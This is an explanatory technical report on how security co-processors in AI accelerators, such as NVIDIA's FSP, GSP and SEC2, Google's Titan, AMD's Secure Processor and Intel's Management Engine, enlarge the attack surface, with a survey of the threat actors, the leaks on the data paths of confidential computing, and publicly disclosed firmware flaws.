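# Security co-processors in AI accelerators: the attack surface they add and how designers limit it

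## What a security co-processor does inside an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). It usually has one or more security co-processors, which are small processors on the chip or beside it on the circuit board. They run their own software, check the rest of the chip as it starts, hold its secret keys and give outsiders evidence of its condition. Most of what a vendor promises about an accelerator's security depends on these co-processors, but their code may contain mistakes and an attacker may be able to reach their inputs.

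AI accelerators need security co-processors because a company that has spent heavily on training a model often runs it on somebody else's servers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 study of NVIDIA's design by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University, points out that code and data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the GPU works on them. That includes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A dishonest server administrator, or an intruder who has taken over the operating system, could copy them. Even if the weights are encrypted on the way to the chip, something has to hold the key, and software on an untrusted server cannot hold it safely. Some part of the chip therefore has to be trustworthy before anything else is, and it needs a way to prove this to a remote customer.

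### The basic terms

The *host* is the server's main processor and its software, which send work and commands to the accelerator. In a typical AI server, this is an Intel or AMD processor running Linux and NVIDIA's driver. *Firmware* is the low-level program that runs on a chip's own internal processors, such as the program inside an NVIDIA GPU that shares out the chip's resources. Vendors need to be able to replace firmware to fix it, so an attacker can try to replace it too.

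The defence starts with the *boot ROM*, the first code a processor runs, which is fixed in the silicon at manufacture and cannot be replaced. When a Google data-centre machine gets power, a small security chip called Titan holds the main processor in reset and runs its own boot ROM. After a self-test for tampering, the boot ROM checks the signature on Titan's firmware and loads it. That firmware then checks the main processor's boot firmware, and Titan releases the main processor only if the check succeeds, according to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*. A start-up in which each stage checks the signature of the next before running it is called a *secure boot*. The boot ROM is the *root of trust*, the component that is assumed to be correct and on which trust in all later components depends, so no later check can make up for a fault in it.

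A remote customer cannot see that a chip booted securely. *Attestation* provides evidence through a signed report that proves the chip's identity and which firmware it runs. A hospital that rents a GPU can request this report, compare it with the values the vendor publishes, and withhold its data if they differ. The report also covers a gap in secure boot. A valid signature shows that firmware is genuine, but it cannot show that the firmware is free of vulnerabilities or that the vendor has not revoked it, as Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) observe in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*.

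The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For the claim that a cloud company cannot read a model on a rented NVIDIA GPU, it includes the firmware on the GPU's control processors, the main processor features that isolate the customer's virtual machine, and the NVIDIA driver inside that virtual machine. A serious mistake in any of these can make the claim false, so designers try to keep the trusted computing base small.

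### One GPU, from power-on to the next customer

NVIDIA's Hopper generation, whose main product is the H100, introduced the first commercial GPU with *confidential computing*, which prevents a machine's operator from reading or altering the workload. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes the earlier steps toward this, which were firmware authentication in the V100, encrypted firmware in the T4, and an external checking chip on Ampere boards. Hopper handles security mainly with three small processors inside the GPU: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and the Secure Processor (SEC2).

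The FSP runs first, starting from its boot ROM as soon as the GPU has power, independently of the host. It finishes its own secure boot before the host's driver loads. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes it as the GPU's internal root of trust. Some boards also have an external root of trust, a Microchip controller outside the GPU. On those boards, both the controller and the FSP's boot ROM check the FSP's firmware. After the FSP has booted, NVIDIA's kernel driver, which runs on the host with operating-system privileges, supplies the GSP's firmware. The FSP verifies NVIDIA's signature on that firmware before the GSP may start.

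The host can also configure the GPU through the FSP. NVIDIA calls the GPU's protected settings "knobs". They include memory error correction, the sharing of one GPU among several virtual machines, the links between GPUs, and confidential computing mode. Each knob has an active value for the current boot and a persistent value, stored on the card, that applies from later boots. Controlling access to these settings through a security processor matters because even a genuine GPU can leave data unprotected if its settings are wrong.

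Once running, the GSP initialises the GPU and manages its resources. It takes commands only from the kernel driver. In confidential mode, it also agrees a master secret with that driver, from which both sides derive the keys for all later traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys on an H100: six for the GSP, six for SEC2, and 32 for the copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory. Using separate keys for each engine and direction, and for privileged and ordinary software, limits what is exposed if one key leaks.

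More software can call SEC2 than the GSP, including both the kernel driver and the user-mode driver of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, which runs inside ordinary applications. SEC2 can decrypt and verify data but cannot encrypt it. According to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 creates the compute protected region, the part of GPU memory that the host cannot access. Gu and colleagues estimate in their 2025 paper that this region may take up about 90 per cent of the memory. Its contents are not encrypted. NVIDIA relies on a hardware firewall to keep others out, reasoning that hardly anyone could open the chip package and probe the memory inside. SEC2 also checks the integrity of commands that applications submit through it, so that the host cannot change them on the way.

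Before sending anything confidential, the customer's virtual machine requests an attestation report from the GPU. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements (cryptographic fingerprints) of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign the report. The report holds 64 records, each with a fingerprint of a component or setting. A program in the virtual machine verifies the certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, checks with NVIDIA's servers whether any have been revoked, and compares the records with NVIDIA's reference values.

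The last job is to clear the GPU after a customer leaves, because it might still hold that customer's data or keys when it passes to another virtual machine. SEC2 can trigger a reset that deletes all session keys and wipes the memory before that memory becomes visible to the rest of the machine again.

Much of this account is inferred, because the firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues instrumented NVIDIA's open-source drivers, watched which processor each message went to, and compared the results with patents and talks. The sources differ on which processor produces the attestation report. The patents name SEC2, while a 2023 talk at NVIDIA's GTC conference named the FSP. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller...*, an NVIDIA engineer wrote that a partition of the GSP signs the messages. The certificates that Gu and colleagues extracted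 support the engineer's account, since the device's identity certificate corresponds to the GSP's boot ROM. They consider the choice between the FSP and SEC2 irrelevant to security because both are inside the trusted boundary. That is right for a customer deciding whether to trust the GPU as a whole, but the signing key's location matters more to anyone looking for weak points. SEC2 takes input from ordinary applications and the GSP does not, and a signing key is safer on the processor with fewer callers.

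### Other kinds of security co-processor

*SoK* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 51 designs for protected computing on accelerators. It finds that accelerators with security support add the same three parts to the compute engine: an encryption module, an attestation module, and a controller that manages the protected environment. Hopper's division of labour is one of many, because vendors differ in where they put these parts and in how much of the work one processor does.

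AMD describes its Secure Processor, formerly called the Platform Security Processor (PSP), as a security co-processor that generates and protects keys and handles secure boot and firmware verification. According to coreboot's *AMD Platform Security Processor (PSP) Firmware Integration Guide*, it sits on the same die as the CPU's x86 cores but runs independently of them. AMD's GPUs also have one, and the Linux kernel documentation for their driver describes firmware updates through its interface.

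Titan is a separate chip that Google may pair with a server's main processor, a management controller or a machine-learning accelerator. It sits between that processor and the flash memory that stores the processor's boot firmware, so one Titan design can serve many kinds of machine. However, somebody with access to the board can get around the firmware check by tampering with the slow connection between the chips. Google therefore pairs Titan with Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip designers build into the silicon of CPUs, GPUs and TPUs, according to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*. Hopper boards with an external controller similarly combine a separate chip with a root of trust inside the GPU. The NVIDIA engineer on the forum explained that the external controller manages the board's flash memory and its updates, which makes it the natural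 place to check what the flash contains.

A discrete cryptographic module is simpler than any of these. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a separate component that stores a key and uses it for a small set of operations: encrypting, decrypting, signing and checking signatures. The paper contrasts it with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can run arbitrary programs and may contain such a module.

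A module with four operations accepts only a few kinds of request, so engineers can hope to examine in advance how it behaves on all of them, and perhaps even prove it correct. The behaviour of a processor that runs arbitrary programs depends on which program is loaded, and the hardware has to isolate that program from everything else on the chip. However, the simpler module cannot check whether its inputs are accurate. If compromised software gives it the fingerprint of the wrong firmware, it will sign a false statement with a valid signature. FSP, GSP and SEC2 lie between the two extremes. They run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so customers cannot load their own programs, but they are general-purpose processors, and NVIDIA can give them new functions with an update.

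### Who the attackers are

A *malicious tenant* is a customer who rents the accelerator in order to attack it. In the usual confidential set-up, the cloud assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine, which has full privileges to configure the GPU. The customer who controls that virtual machine can therefore send the co-processors anything the driver could. The attacker usually wants somebody else's data. Google lists an attack in which a customer on a bare-metal server, with no cloud software underneath, searches the attached devices for one with a flaw, plants something there and waits for the next customer. Wang and colleagues add an attack on accelerators shared by several tenants, in which a hostile program runs beside the victim's and spies on it.

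Confidential computing mainly addresses the threat of a *compromised host*, where an intruder controls the operating system or the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. The intruder can then write new firmware to the GPU, change its settings, move it from one virtual machine to another, and read or alter all traffic between the GPU and the main processor.

A *cloud insider* may get the same control with a valid password. Google Cloud mentions insiders who install old, genuine firmware to exploit its known vulnerabilities. A signature check alone would not stop this. Repair technicians can also attach hostile devices or debugging tools.

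A *supplier* can deliver a machine with malicious firmware, and a third party can install such firmware while the machine is in transit. Attestation helps against both as long as the attacker lacks the vendor's signing keys, but it does not help against the chip's own vendor, because every certificate in the chain leads back to that company.

The remaining attacker is the *owner with physical access*, who can work on the chip in a private laboratory for as long as necessary. Vendors mostly do not claim to withstand this attacker. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists software attacks, the reinstallation of old software and basic physical attacks, such as a probe on the connection to the host, among the threats NVIDIA addresses, but excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. These exclusions are reasonable for a cloud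 customer, because the cloud company has a reputation to lose. They are a serious limitation for proposals to have chips report on, or restrict, their owners' use of them. O'Gara and colleagues write that the physical security of present devices is not designed for untrusted operators.

### The trade

A security co-processor improves protection against most of these attackers. The GPU rejects firmware without NVIDIA's signature, a probe on the connection to the host picks up mostly encrypted traffic, and the next tenant gets cleared memory. But each protection depends on added firmware being correct, and on added channels through which the host or a tenant can send messages to that firmware. These channels enlarge the accelerator's *attack surface*, the set of points where an attacker can send input to a system, read from it or disturb it.

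The added code also has unusually broad access. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, the most trusted class of firmware on Ampere and earlier GPUs "has access to pretty much everything on the chip". A bug that would crash an ordinary application could, in this firmware, give an attacker the keys, settings and protected memory. O'Gara and colleagues expect that the more of the chip a monitoring processor can observe, the larger the attack surface and the greater the risk that confidential data leaks through the processor.

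## How the added processor widens the attack surface

An attacker who wants to take over a security co-processor has to get some input to it, such as a command, a firmware image or a block of data to decrypt. The co-processor adds interfaces through which input can enter the accelerator, and firmware that has to interpret whatever arrives. A flaw in that firmware can give the attacker the co-processor's privileges, which are usually far greater than those of the program that sent the input. The attack may also go unnoticed, because the host's security software cannot see most of what happens inside the co-processor.

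### More code

Firmware that handles outside input can have ordinary bugs. For example, it might write past the end of its buffer because it didn't check the length stated in a message. NVIDIA's firmware is closed, so outsiders cannot count its lines, but the company's open-source driver gives a partial idea of how much code confidential computing needs. Wang and colleagues counted 9,612 lines in the driver dedicated to supporting it on the H100: 3,070 for attestation, 2,547 for access control, 2,456 for encryption, and the rest for other tasks such as handling faults. The trusted computing base includes the whole driver, which has about 1.4 million lines, as well as the co-processors' firmware.

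Extra firmware is a bigger problem for designs that try to keep the trusted computing base small. *MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examines the small controller that schedules work inside Arm's Mali GPUs. Researchers had built protected environments for these GPUs with only about 5,000 lines of trusted code, without considering the controller's firmware. The code related to that firmware is about 60,000 lines long, and bringing it into the protected environment to verify it would make the trusted code about 13 times as large.

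A simple model gives a feel for the effect of size. The numbers here are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose that exploitable flaws occur independently of one another, at an average of *d* per line, in a program of *N* lines. The expected number of flaws is *dN*. Under these assumptions the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of no flaw is e^(−*dN*) and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*dN*). With 0.01 exploitable flaws per 1,000 lines, the results are:

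| Lines of code | Expected flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.05 | about 5% |
| 60,000 | 0.6 | about 45% |
| 500,000 | 5 | about 99% |

The chance of a flaw does not rise in proportion to a program's size. Halving the largest program would still leave a 92% chance, so modestly trimming a big program does little to lower it. A designer who wants a low chance needs a program that is small in absolute terms.

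The model is crude, and nobody outside NVIDIA knows its main input, the density of exploitable flaws in this firmware. The figure used here is a guess. If the density were ten times lower, the chance of at least one such flaw in 500,000 lines would fall from 99% to 39%. Flaws also cluster, because one hurried programmer or one badly designed message format can produce several. If they came in groups of five at the original density, 500,000 lines would contain one group on average, and the chance of at least one flaw would be 63%. But a program with one known flaw would then probably have others nearby.

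A mistake in code that only processes data signed by the vendor is much harder to exploit than one in code that reads messages from a customer. A better version of the model would count only the lines that an attacker's input can reach, a number that differs between attackers.

The formula also doesn't account for how flaws are distributed across a fleet. If each of 10,000 chips had an independent 5% chance of a manufacturing defect, an operator would expect about 500 defective chips. But every chip of the design runs the same firmware, so a 5% chance of a firmware flaw is a 5% chance that all 10,000 chips are vulnerable at once. An attacker can buy one chip, study it without time pressure and use the result against all the others.

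### More interfaces

Gu and colleagues made the most detailed public measurements of the interfaces around NVIDIA's co-processors. On a server with AMD processors and eight H100 GPUs, they assigned one GPU to a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host cannot read. They recorded the drivers' exchanges with the GPU and inspected the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile administrator would.

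The largest interface connects the kernel driver to the GSP. The researchers decoded 1,588 types of command on it using definitions from NVIDIA's software development kit. Each type may have its own parameters, and the firmware has to reject bad values in all of them. In confidential mode, a hostile host cannot compose a valid command, because the driver encrypts the contents of each command with a session key and the GSP checks their integrity. A customer who controls the virtual machine has the key, so they can send any type of command.

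The host can also reach the GPU through its control registers, which hold its settings and status and appear to the host as a 16 MB window of memory addresses. In normal operation, administrators can read and write these registers freely. Confidential mode turns on a filter that blocks access to most of them. Gu and colleagues read the entire window in four-byte fields, about 4.2 million in all, with protection off and again with it on. With protection off, 7.94% of the fields returned non-zero values and 80.25% returned error codes. With protection on, 99.78% returned zero, and 1,042 fields, or 0.02%, still returned non-zero values.

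The filter therefore removes nearly all of this interface, but the scan cannot show whether the rest is safe. NVIDIA does not document most of the registers. A field that returns zero may be blocked, may not exist, or may be readable and hold zero. The scan only read the fields, so it does not show which ones the host can change. The researchers ask NVIDIA to explain what the 1,042 fields do and why managing the GPU requires them.

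The H100's 44 session keys also show what its interfaces carry. The GSP's keys cover commands, memory transfers and reports of memory faults. SEC2 has an encryption key and a signing key for each of three uses: work from applications, work from the drivers, and the clearing of memory. These keys protect traffic to SEC2 but not its replies, because SEC2 cannot encrypt. This gap reappears in the study's findings.

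### What leaks on the six data paths

The customer's virtual machine and the GPU cannot read each other's protected memory directly, so they exchange data through staging buffers in ordinary memory, which the host can also read and change. The sender encrypts or signs the data before putting it there, and the receiver decrypts or checks it. Gu and colleagues identified six data paths that work this way and examined each for leaks and opportunities to interfere.

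| Data path | Observed leak | Possible weakness only |
|---|---|---|
| Commands between driver and GSP | Queue positions and message headers | The host might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | None directly | Timing might reveal the size of a transfer |
| GPU memory faults | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs (low risk) | None reported |
| Unified virtual memory | SEC2's queue data and completion signals | The host might point SEC2 at the wrong commands |
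| Memory clearing | The clearing commands, which are signed but not encrypted | The host might falsify the completion signal |
| CUDA operations | Unknown | Unknown |

The leaks reveal activity around the data, but none of them exposed a model's weights or a user's prompts. Gu and colleagues write that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". On the command path, the host can see when commands are waiting and when the GSP has handled them. It can also identify some longer commands with high accuracy from their length. This could help someone infer what kind of work a customer is doing.

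The researchers inferred the possible weaknesses from the design and report no working attack based on them. For the timing result, they recorded all 4,394 memory transfers through the GSP during one virtual machine's lifetime. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. An observer might therefore be able to tell large transfers from small ones, but the researchers did not recover any secret this way. On the unified virtual memory path, which gives the main processor and the GPU a single shared range of addresses, SEC2 checks the signature on its commands, so it should reject any that the host has altered, even if the host misdirects it.

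The false completion signal deserves more attention than its place in the table suggests, because the driver relies on the completion signal to know that SEC2 has finished erasing a block of memory, and SEC2 has no key to protect that signal.

The last row is the most important because CUDA operations carry the customer's data, the model's weights and the programs that run on the GPU. It is also the path outsiders know least about. The researchers could see the CUDA software fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, but NVIDIA keeps the rest of that software closed. They describe how it probably protects the data and label their description as speculation.

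For the paths they could examine, Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the queue data along with the commands, and making transfer times constant or adding random variation to them. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team.

Most of these leaks were already part of the accelerator's attack surface. Without confidential mode, the host could see the same queue data and the contents too. The study is therefore better evidence of gaps in the new protection than of new dangers in the co-processors' firmware, which the researchers could not inspect.

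### How compatibility adds complexity

Gu and colleagues attribute much of this unevenness to compatibility. NVIDIA wanted existing AI programs to run in confidential mode without changes, so it added protection on top of older components, whose designers had assumed a trusted host. Those components move data by different mechanisms and in different formats and sizes. Engineers had to adapt each one separately, and any of these adaptations could leave something exposed.

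Unified virtual memory shows how much complexity this can add. In normal operation, the driver writes commands into shared memory, and a copy engine fetches and runs them. In confidential mode, the host could read or change anything left there, so the driver first sends SEC2 signed commands that set up 16 pairs of channels inside the GPU's protected memory. For each later operation, the driver encrypts the commands and leaves them in a staging buffer. One channel in a pair copies them into protected memory, decrypts them and launches them on another copy engine, while the other channel keeps the steps synchronized. These later stages are well protected, but SEC2's own queue, which starts the process, is exposed.

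Trusted I/O would remove some of this machinery by letting the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly, once the virtual machine has verified the GPU's identity and firmware. Programmers would no longer have to decide which objects to encrypt before they enter a staging buffer. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for the link encryption and device authentication that trusted I/O requires. NVIDIA's driver release 590 still used staging buffers on Hopper and its successor, Blackwell.

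Trusted I/O requires a security manager inside the device, which is another trusted component, and it gives the GPU access to memory it previously could not access. A flaw in the GPU's firmware could then expose the virtual machine's private memory as well as the GPU's.

### More privilege

The harm from a flaw depends on what the flawed code is allowed to do. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines a party as privileged on a GPU if its powers equal the kernel driver's, such as reading any part of GPU memory or issuing control commands. An ordinary GPU program has none of these powers because the driver and the hardware confine it to its own memory. The GSP has them because it needs them to manage the GPU. A flaw in how SEC2 handles work from ordinary applications would give the least trusted software in the system a path to some of the most trusted.

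Designers of protected environments for Arm's Mali GPUs overlooked this privilege in the GPU's controller. The environments kept the operating system away from sensitive data but trusted the GPU itself, as *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) observes. Lu and colleagues found that the GPU accepted controller firmware without verifying it, and that the controller could reach the protected memory. An attacker who controlled the operating system could therefore supply firmware that read data the operating system itself could not. *FAARM* (2025) says that such an attacker could also silently alter an AI model's results, and considers this the worse outcome. It proposes that the most privileged firmware on the main processor should authenticate the controller's firmware before it runs. NVIDIA's FSP already checks the GSP's firmware in a similar way.

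An attacker with privileged access to the GPU can also take control of the host. Lin and colleagues ran an ordinary program on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation GPU and used Rowhammer, which changes bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, to gain access to all of the GPU's memory. They then altered data that the GPU can write and the host's driver trusts, which gave them full control of the host. The attack worked even though the host's hardware restricted which parts of its memory the GPU could access.

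The attack did not pass through a security co-processor, and it required the GPU's memory error correction to be off. The researchers also note that nobody has yet demonstrated Rowhammer on the type of memory that data-centre GPUs use. But the attack's last step is also relevant to the GSP, which communicates with the same driver and already has the privileges that the attacking program had to obtain. If an attacker took over the GSP, any data the driver accepted from it without checking could become a route to the main processor. In confidential mode, that driver runs inside the customer's virtual machine, so the customer would be the first victim.

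Leaving out the co-processor also carries risk, because its security functions would have to run somewhere else. Wang and colleagues describe two research designs, Cronus and Honeycomb, that put such functions in the small, highly privileged software that manages protected environments on the main processor, adding about 6,400 and 22,000 lines of code respectively. They regard this as a misuse of high privilege and suggest moving such code elsewhere, for example to a co-processor. A flaw in the co-processor would endanger the accelerator but not necessarily everything on the server. How much the move helps depends on how well the hardware separates the accelerator from the rest of the server.

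### Less visibility for the host's defences

A company that suspects a break-in on a server can inspect the memory and check whether the running programs behave as expected. The host can do very little of this on a GPU in confidential mode. The filter that hides the control registers from a dishonest administrator also hides them from one who is investigating an attack, and neither can read the GPU's protected memory.

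A tenant looking for a flaw in the GSP can send it malformed commands, which travel encrypted from the tenant's virtual machine through the staging buffer. Monitoring software on the host can see that messages are passing and roughly how long they are, but it cannot read them to recognise an attack. Gu and colleagues recommend that NVIDIA also encrypt the queue data. This would reveal less about honest customers to a hostile administrator, but it would also leave the cloud company with less information about hostile tenants.

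Attestation makes up for only part of this. Its fingerprints identify the firmware that the GPU loaded, but an attacker who exploits a flaw in genuine firmware while it is running does not need to change the loaded image, so a later report could still match NVIDIA's reference values. Attestation is more useful once the flaw is known, because customers can then refuse any GPU whose report shows the vulnerable version.

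Closed firmware also limits who can look for flaws in it. Lu and colleagues note that users cannot audit Arm's controller firmware, which passes from Arm to device makers under confidentiality agreements and then to developers and users. Some device makers post it on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, where an attacker could trick people into downloading a false copy. If the GPU does not verify its firmware, the false copy gives the attacker access to the GPU without first breaking into the host.

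### Attacks removed and attacks added

Whether a security co-processor is worth its risks depends on the attacker. For each attacker, the co-processor's net benefit is the expected harm from the attacks it removes minus the expected harm from the attacks it adds, where expected harm is the chance that an attack succeeds multiplied by the damage it would do. Counting flaws is not enough, because one attacker may be able to reach a flaw that another cannot.

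The co-processor helps against a hostile administrator who controls the host. With protection off, that person can read the GPU's memory through its normal interfaces and so can copy a customer's model without exploiting a flaw. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), confidential mode now protects model weights, prompts, intermediate results and generated text in the virtual machine's memory, on the link to the GPU, in GPU memory and on NVLink, the connection between GPUs. Gu and colleagues report that the older Hopper generation left NVLink traffic unencrypted, so Blackwell removes an attack that Hopper allowed. With protection on, the administrator must find an exploitable flaw in the firmware or another part of the trusted computing base, which is much harder than reading the memory directly, even if such a flaw certainly exists.

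The protection against a malicious tenant is less certain. Encryption between the virtual machine and the GPU does not stop this attacker, who controls the virtual machine and already has the keys. Some attacks do become harder, because the GPU rejects unsigned firmware that a tenant might otherwise leave behind to attack the next customer, and SEC2 erases the memory between customers. But the tenant can send every kind of command the driver can to firmware that controls the GPU, over a channel the cloud company cannot inspect.

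According to Gu and colleagues, the GSP took over initialisation and resource management tasks from the kernel driver. On a rented GPU, that driver runs inside the tenant's own virtual machine, where a flaw in it gives tenants little they did not already have. A flaw in the same function on the GSP could give the tenant new privileges, and perhaps a way to reach the next customer's data. No public measurement shows whether the attacks this change makes possible outweigh those it prevents.

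The added processor can help some users much more than others, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose it cuts an administrator's chance of stealing a model within a year from 100% to 10%, because the theft now requires a firmware flaw. Suppose also that a tenant's chance of reaching another customer's data starts at 2%, falls by 1.5 percentage points because of signed firmware and memory clearing, and rises by 2 points because of flaws in the new firmware, ending at 2.5%. A customer who does not trust the cloud company should gladly accept a half-point rise in the risk from other tenants in return for a 90-point drop in the risk from administrators. A company that trusts its own administrators but rents its GPUs to strangers gains much less, and might be worse off.

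Relying on a co-processor for something new can also increase the expected harm from its flaws, even if the hardware stays the same. O'Gara and colleagues consider using existing security components to verify how owners use their AI chips. They warn that these components would then become much more attractive targets, and that a successful attack could do much more harm.

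## Flaws found in shipped security processors

Researchers and vendors have found exploitable flaws in security co-processors from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, in some cases in the boot ROM, which holds the first code that the processor runs. Vendors can fix a mistake in replaceable firmware with an update, but a mistake in the boot ROM lasts as long as the chip. Physical attacks can succeed even if the code contains no mistakes, because the attacker disturbs or observes the hardware that runs it.

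Vendors usually rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, what privileges they need and how much harm they can do.

### Firmware that mishandles input

The case closest to a data-centre accelerator is the DGX Spark, a desktop computer that NVIDIA sells for AI development. Its GB10 chip combines 20 Arm cores with a GPU based on Blackwell, an architecture NVIDIA also uses in data centres. At the 2025 Hot Chips conference, NVIDIA listed two security processors on the chip. SROOT handles secure boot and manages NVIDIA's secrets, while OSROOT authenticates and measures the operating system and the firmware that starts it.

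In November 2025, NVIDIA disclosed 14 flaws in the DGX Spark. Twelve were in SROOT, one was in OSROOT and one was in the chip's hardware controls, according to BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA releases security update for DGX Spark AI computing platform*. The twelve in SROOT fall into these classes:

| Class of flaw in SROOT | Number | NVIDIA's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Poor control of privileges | 1 | 9.3 |
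| Writing outside a memory buffer | 2 | 7.8, 6.7 |
| Other memory errors | 3 | 5.7, 4.4, 4.3 |
| Poor checking of input or integrity | 2 | 5.7, 5.7 |
| Reusing a resource unsafely | 3 | 4.4, 3.3, 2.3 |
| Wrong order of execution | 1 | 3.2 |

The most severe flaw, CVE-2025-33187, could let an attacker reach protected areas of the chip and perhaps run code there. Five of the twelve flaws are memory errors, including the missing length check. The reuse flaws could disclose information that the firmware failed to erase before something else used the same resource. For at least two of them, NVIDIA assumed that the attacker already had high privileges, which lowers the severity score. The lower score is less reassuring on a rented GPU, where a malicious tenant often already has those privileges.

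The scores themselves need some care. NVIDIA's vulnerability records, which appear alongside BSI's *Lenovo PGX Workstation (ThinkStation)* (2025), a notice from Germany's federal cybersecurity office, give the inputs to each calculation. Two of the SROOT flaws have the same inputs as Intel's most severe Management Engine flaws of 2017, apart from the two in this table:

| Flaw | Privileges the attacker needs | Harm spreads beyond the flawed component | Score |
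|---|---|---|---|
| SROOT, control of privileges | None | Yes | 9.3 |
| Intel Management Engine, buffer overflows | High | Yes | 8.2 |
| SROOT, CVE-2025-33190, out-of-bounds write | High | No | 6.7 |

NVIDIA's description of the 9.3 flaw mentions an attacker with privileged access, but NVIDIA scored it as if the attacker needed no privileges. If it were scored as requiring high privileges, it would get 8.2. The out-of-bounds write received 6.7 because NVIDIA judged that the harm would stay within the component, which is hard to reconcile with SROOT's role as a root of trust. If the harm did spread, this flaw would also score 8.2. A buyer who compares vendors by their highest scores would therefore partly be comparing how each vendor's staff make these judgments.

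NVIDIA fixed all 14 flaws with one software update, OTA0. Its own offensive security team had found them, according to Rewterz's *NVIDIA DGX Spark Flaws Enable RCE and DoS Attacks* (2025), and heise online's *Nvidia DGX Spark, NeMo* reported no known attacks at the time. Other companies also sell computers with the same flaws. BSI listed all 14 for Lenovo's ThinkStation PGX, whose owners needed a firmware update from Lenovo.

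The DGX Spark flaws show that NVIDIA shipped a recent AI product with ordinary memory errors in its root of trust. They do not prove that an H100 is vulnerable, because data-centre GPUs boot from the FSP and NVIDIA's DGX Spark bulletins do not cover those GPUs.

#### Intel's Management Engine

Intel's Management Engine is a separate processor in the chipset of Intel computers. It authenticates firmware for other parts of the machine, holds keys and, on many business computers, provides remote management. Intel calls the server version Server Platform Services and the version for low-power chips Trusted Execution Engine.

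In 2017, Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of the security company Positive Technologies reported buffer overflows in all three versions of Intel's security processor firmware. Their findings led Intel to review all of the firmware, and in November it disclosed eight flaws (Intel, 2017). The overflows were in the kernel, the most privileged part of the firmware, and scored 8.2 for severity. A second group of flaws, scoring 7.5, could let an unauthorised process read privileged content. Each group has one entry per version, which suggests that Intel had used the same faulty code in all three. The affected processors ranged from cheap Celerons to the Xeons in servers.

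An attacker could run code that neither the user nor the operating system could see. They could also impersonate the Management Engine, which would undermine the attestation that depends on it. Most of the flaws required access to the machine. An attacker could also exploit one flaw, in the remote management software, over a network, but only if they already had administrator rights.

Intel issued new firmware, which owners had to get from their computer's maker. It planned no update for versions 6 and 7 of the Management Engine, which it no longer supported. To restore a computer fully, the owner also had to update a second piece of Intel software so that the machine could receive its keys again.

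After the 2017 review, Intel disclosed another 13 flaws in the same family of products, by then called the Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME), in May (Intel, 2019). The worst, with a severity score of 9.0, was a buffer overflow that an attacker could reach over the network without logging in. It affected only version 12 of the firmware, which came after the versions in the 2017 bulletin, so the mistake was probably introduced in new code. Even a thorough review can't cover code written later, so each new version needs its own review.

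#### AMD's TPM code

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a standard component that stores keys and signs reports about how a computer started. It can be a separate chip, but most recent AMD processors can run one as a program, called a firmware TPM. The AMD Secure Processor runs this program, as Techzine's account of the fix for an earlier flaw shows. Some AMD chips also contain Pluton, a security processor designed by Microsoft, which has its own TPM.

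The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, publishes reference code that manufacturers can build into their products, so a mistake in it can appear in many companies' products. In 2025 the group reported an out-of-bounds read in this code, a flaw in which the program reads past the end of its buffer. According to AMD's *TPM Reference Implementation*, ordinary applications could trigger it with malicious commands and might read data stored in the TPM or make the TPM stop working. Techzine reported that the flaw could expose up to 65,535 bytes and had a severity score of 6.6.

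AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes two further flaws in the reference code, which became public in 2026. The first, CVE-2026-6726, is an information leak with a score of 8.5. A local attacker with elevated privileges could use it to obtain a genuine certificate for a false TPM key, and then sign false attestations with that key. The second, CVE-2026-6727, scores 8.3 and is a *side channel*, a leak of secrets through timing, power use or other physical effects. In this case, the time the TPM takes to decrypt a message reveals something about the result. An attacker could use this to read data encrypted for the TPM's permanent identity key, or to falsify attestation keys. AMD calculated both scores with a newer version of CVSS than NVIDIA and Intel used, so they are not directly comparable with the scores above.

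Neither description mentions running code on the Secure Processor, but a forged attestation can hide a compromised machine from a remote customer. Unlike a buffer overflow, the timing flaw may leak information even when the program computes the right answer for every input, so testing only for crashes or wrong outputs would miss it.

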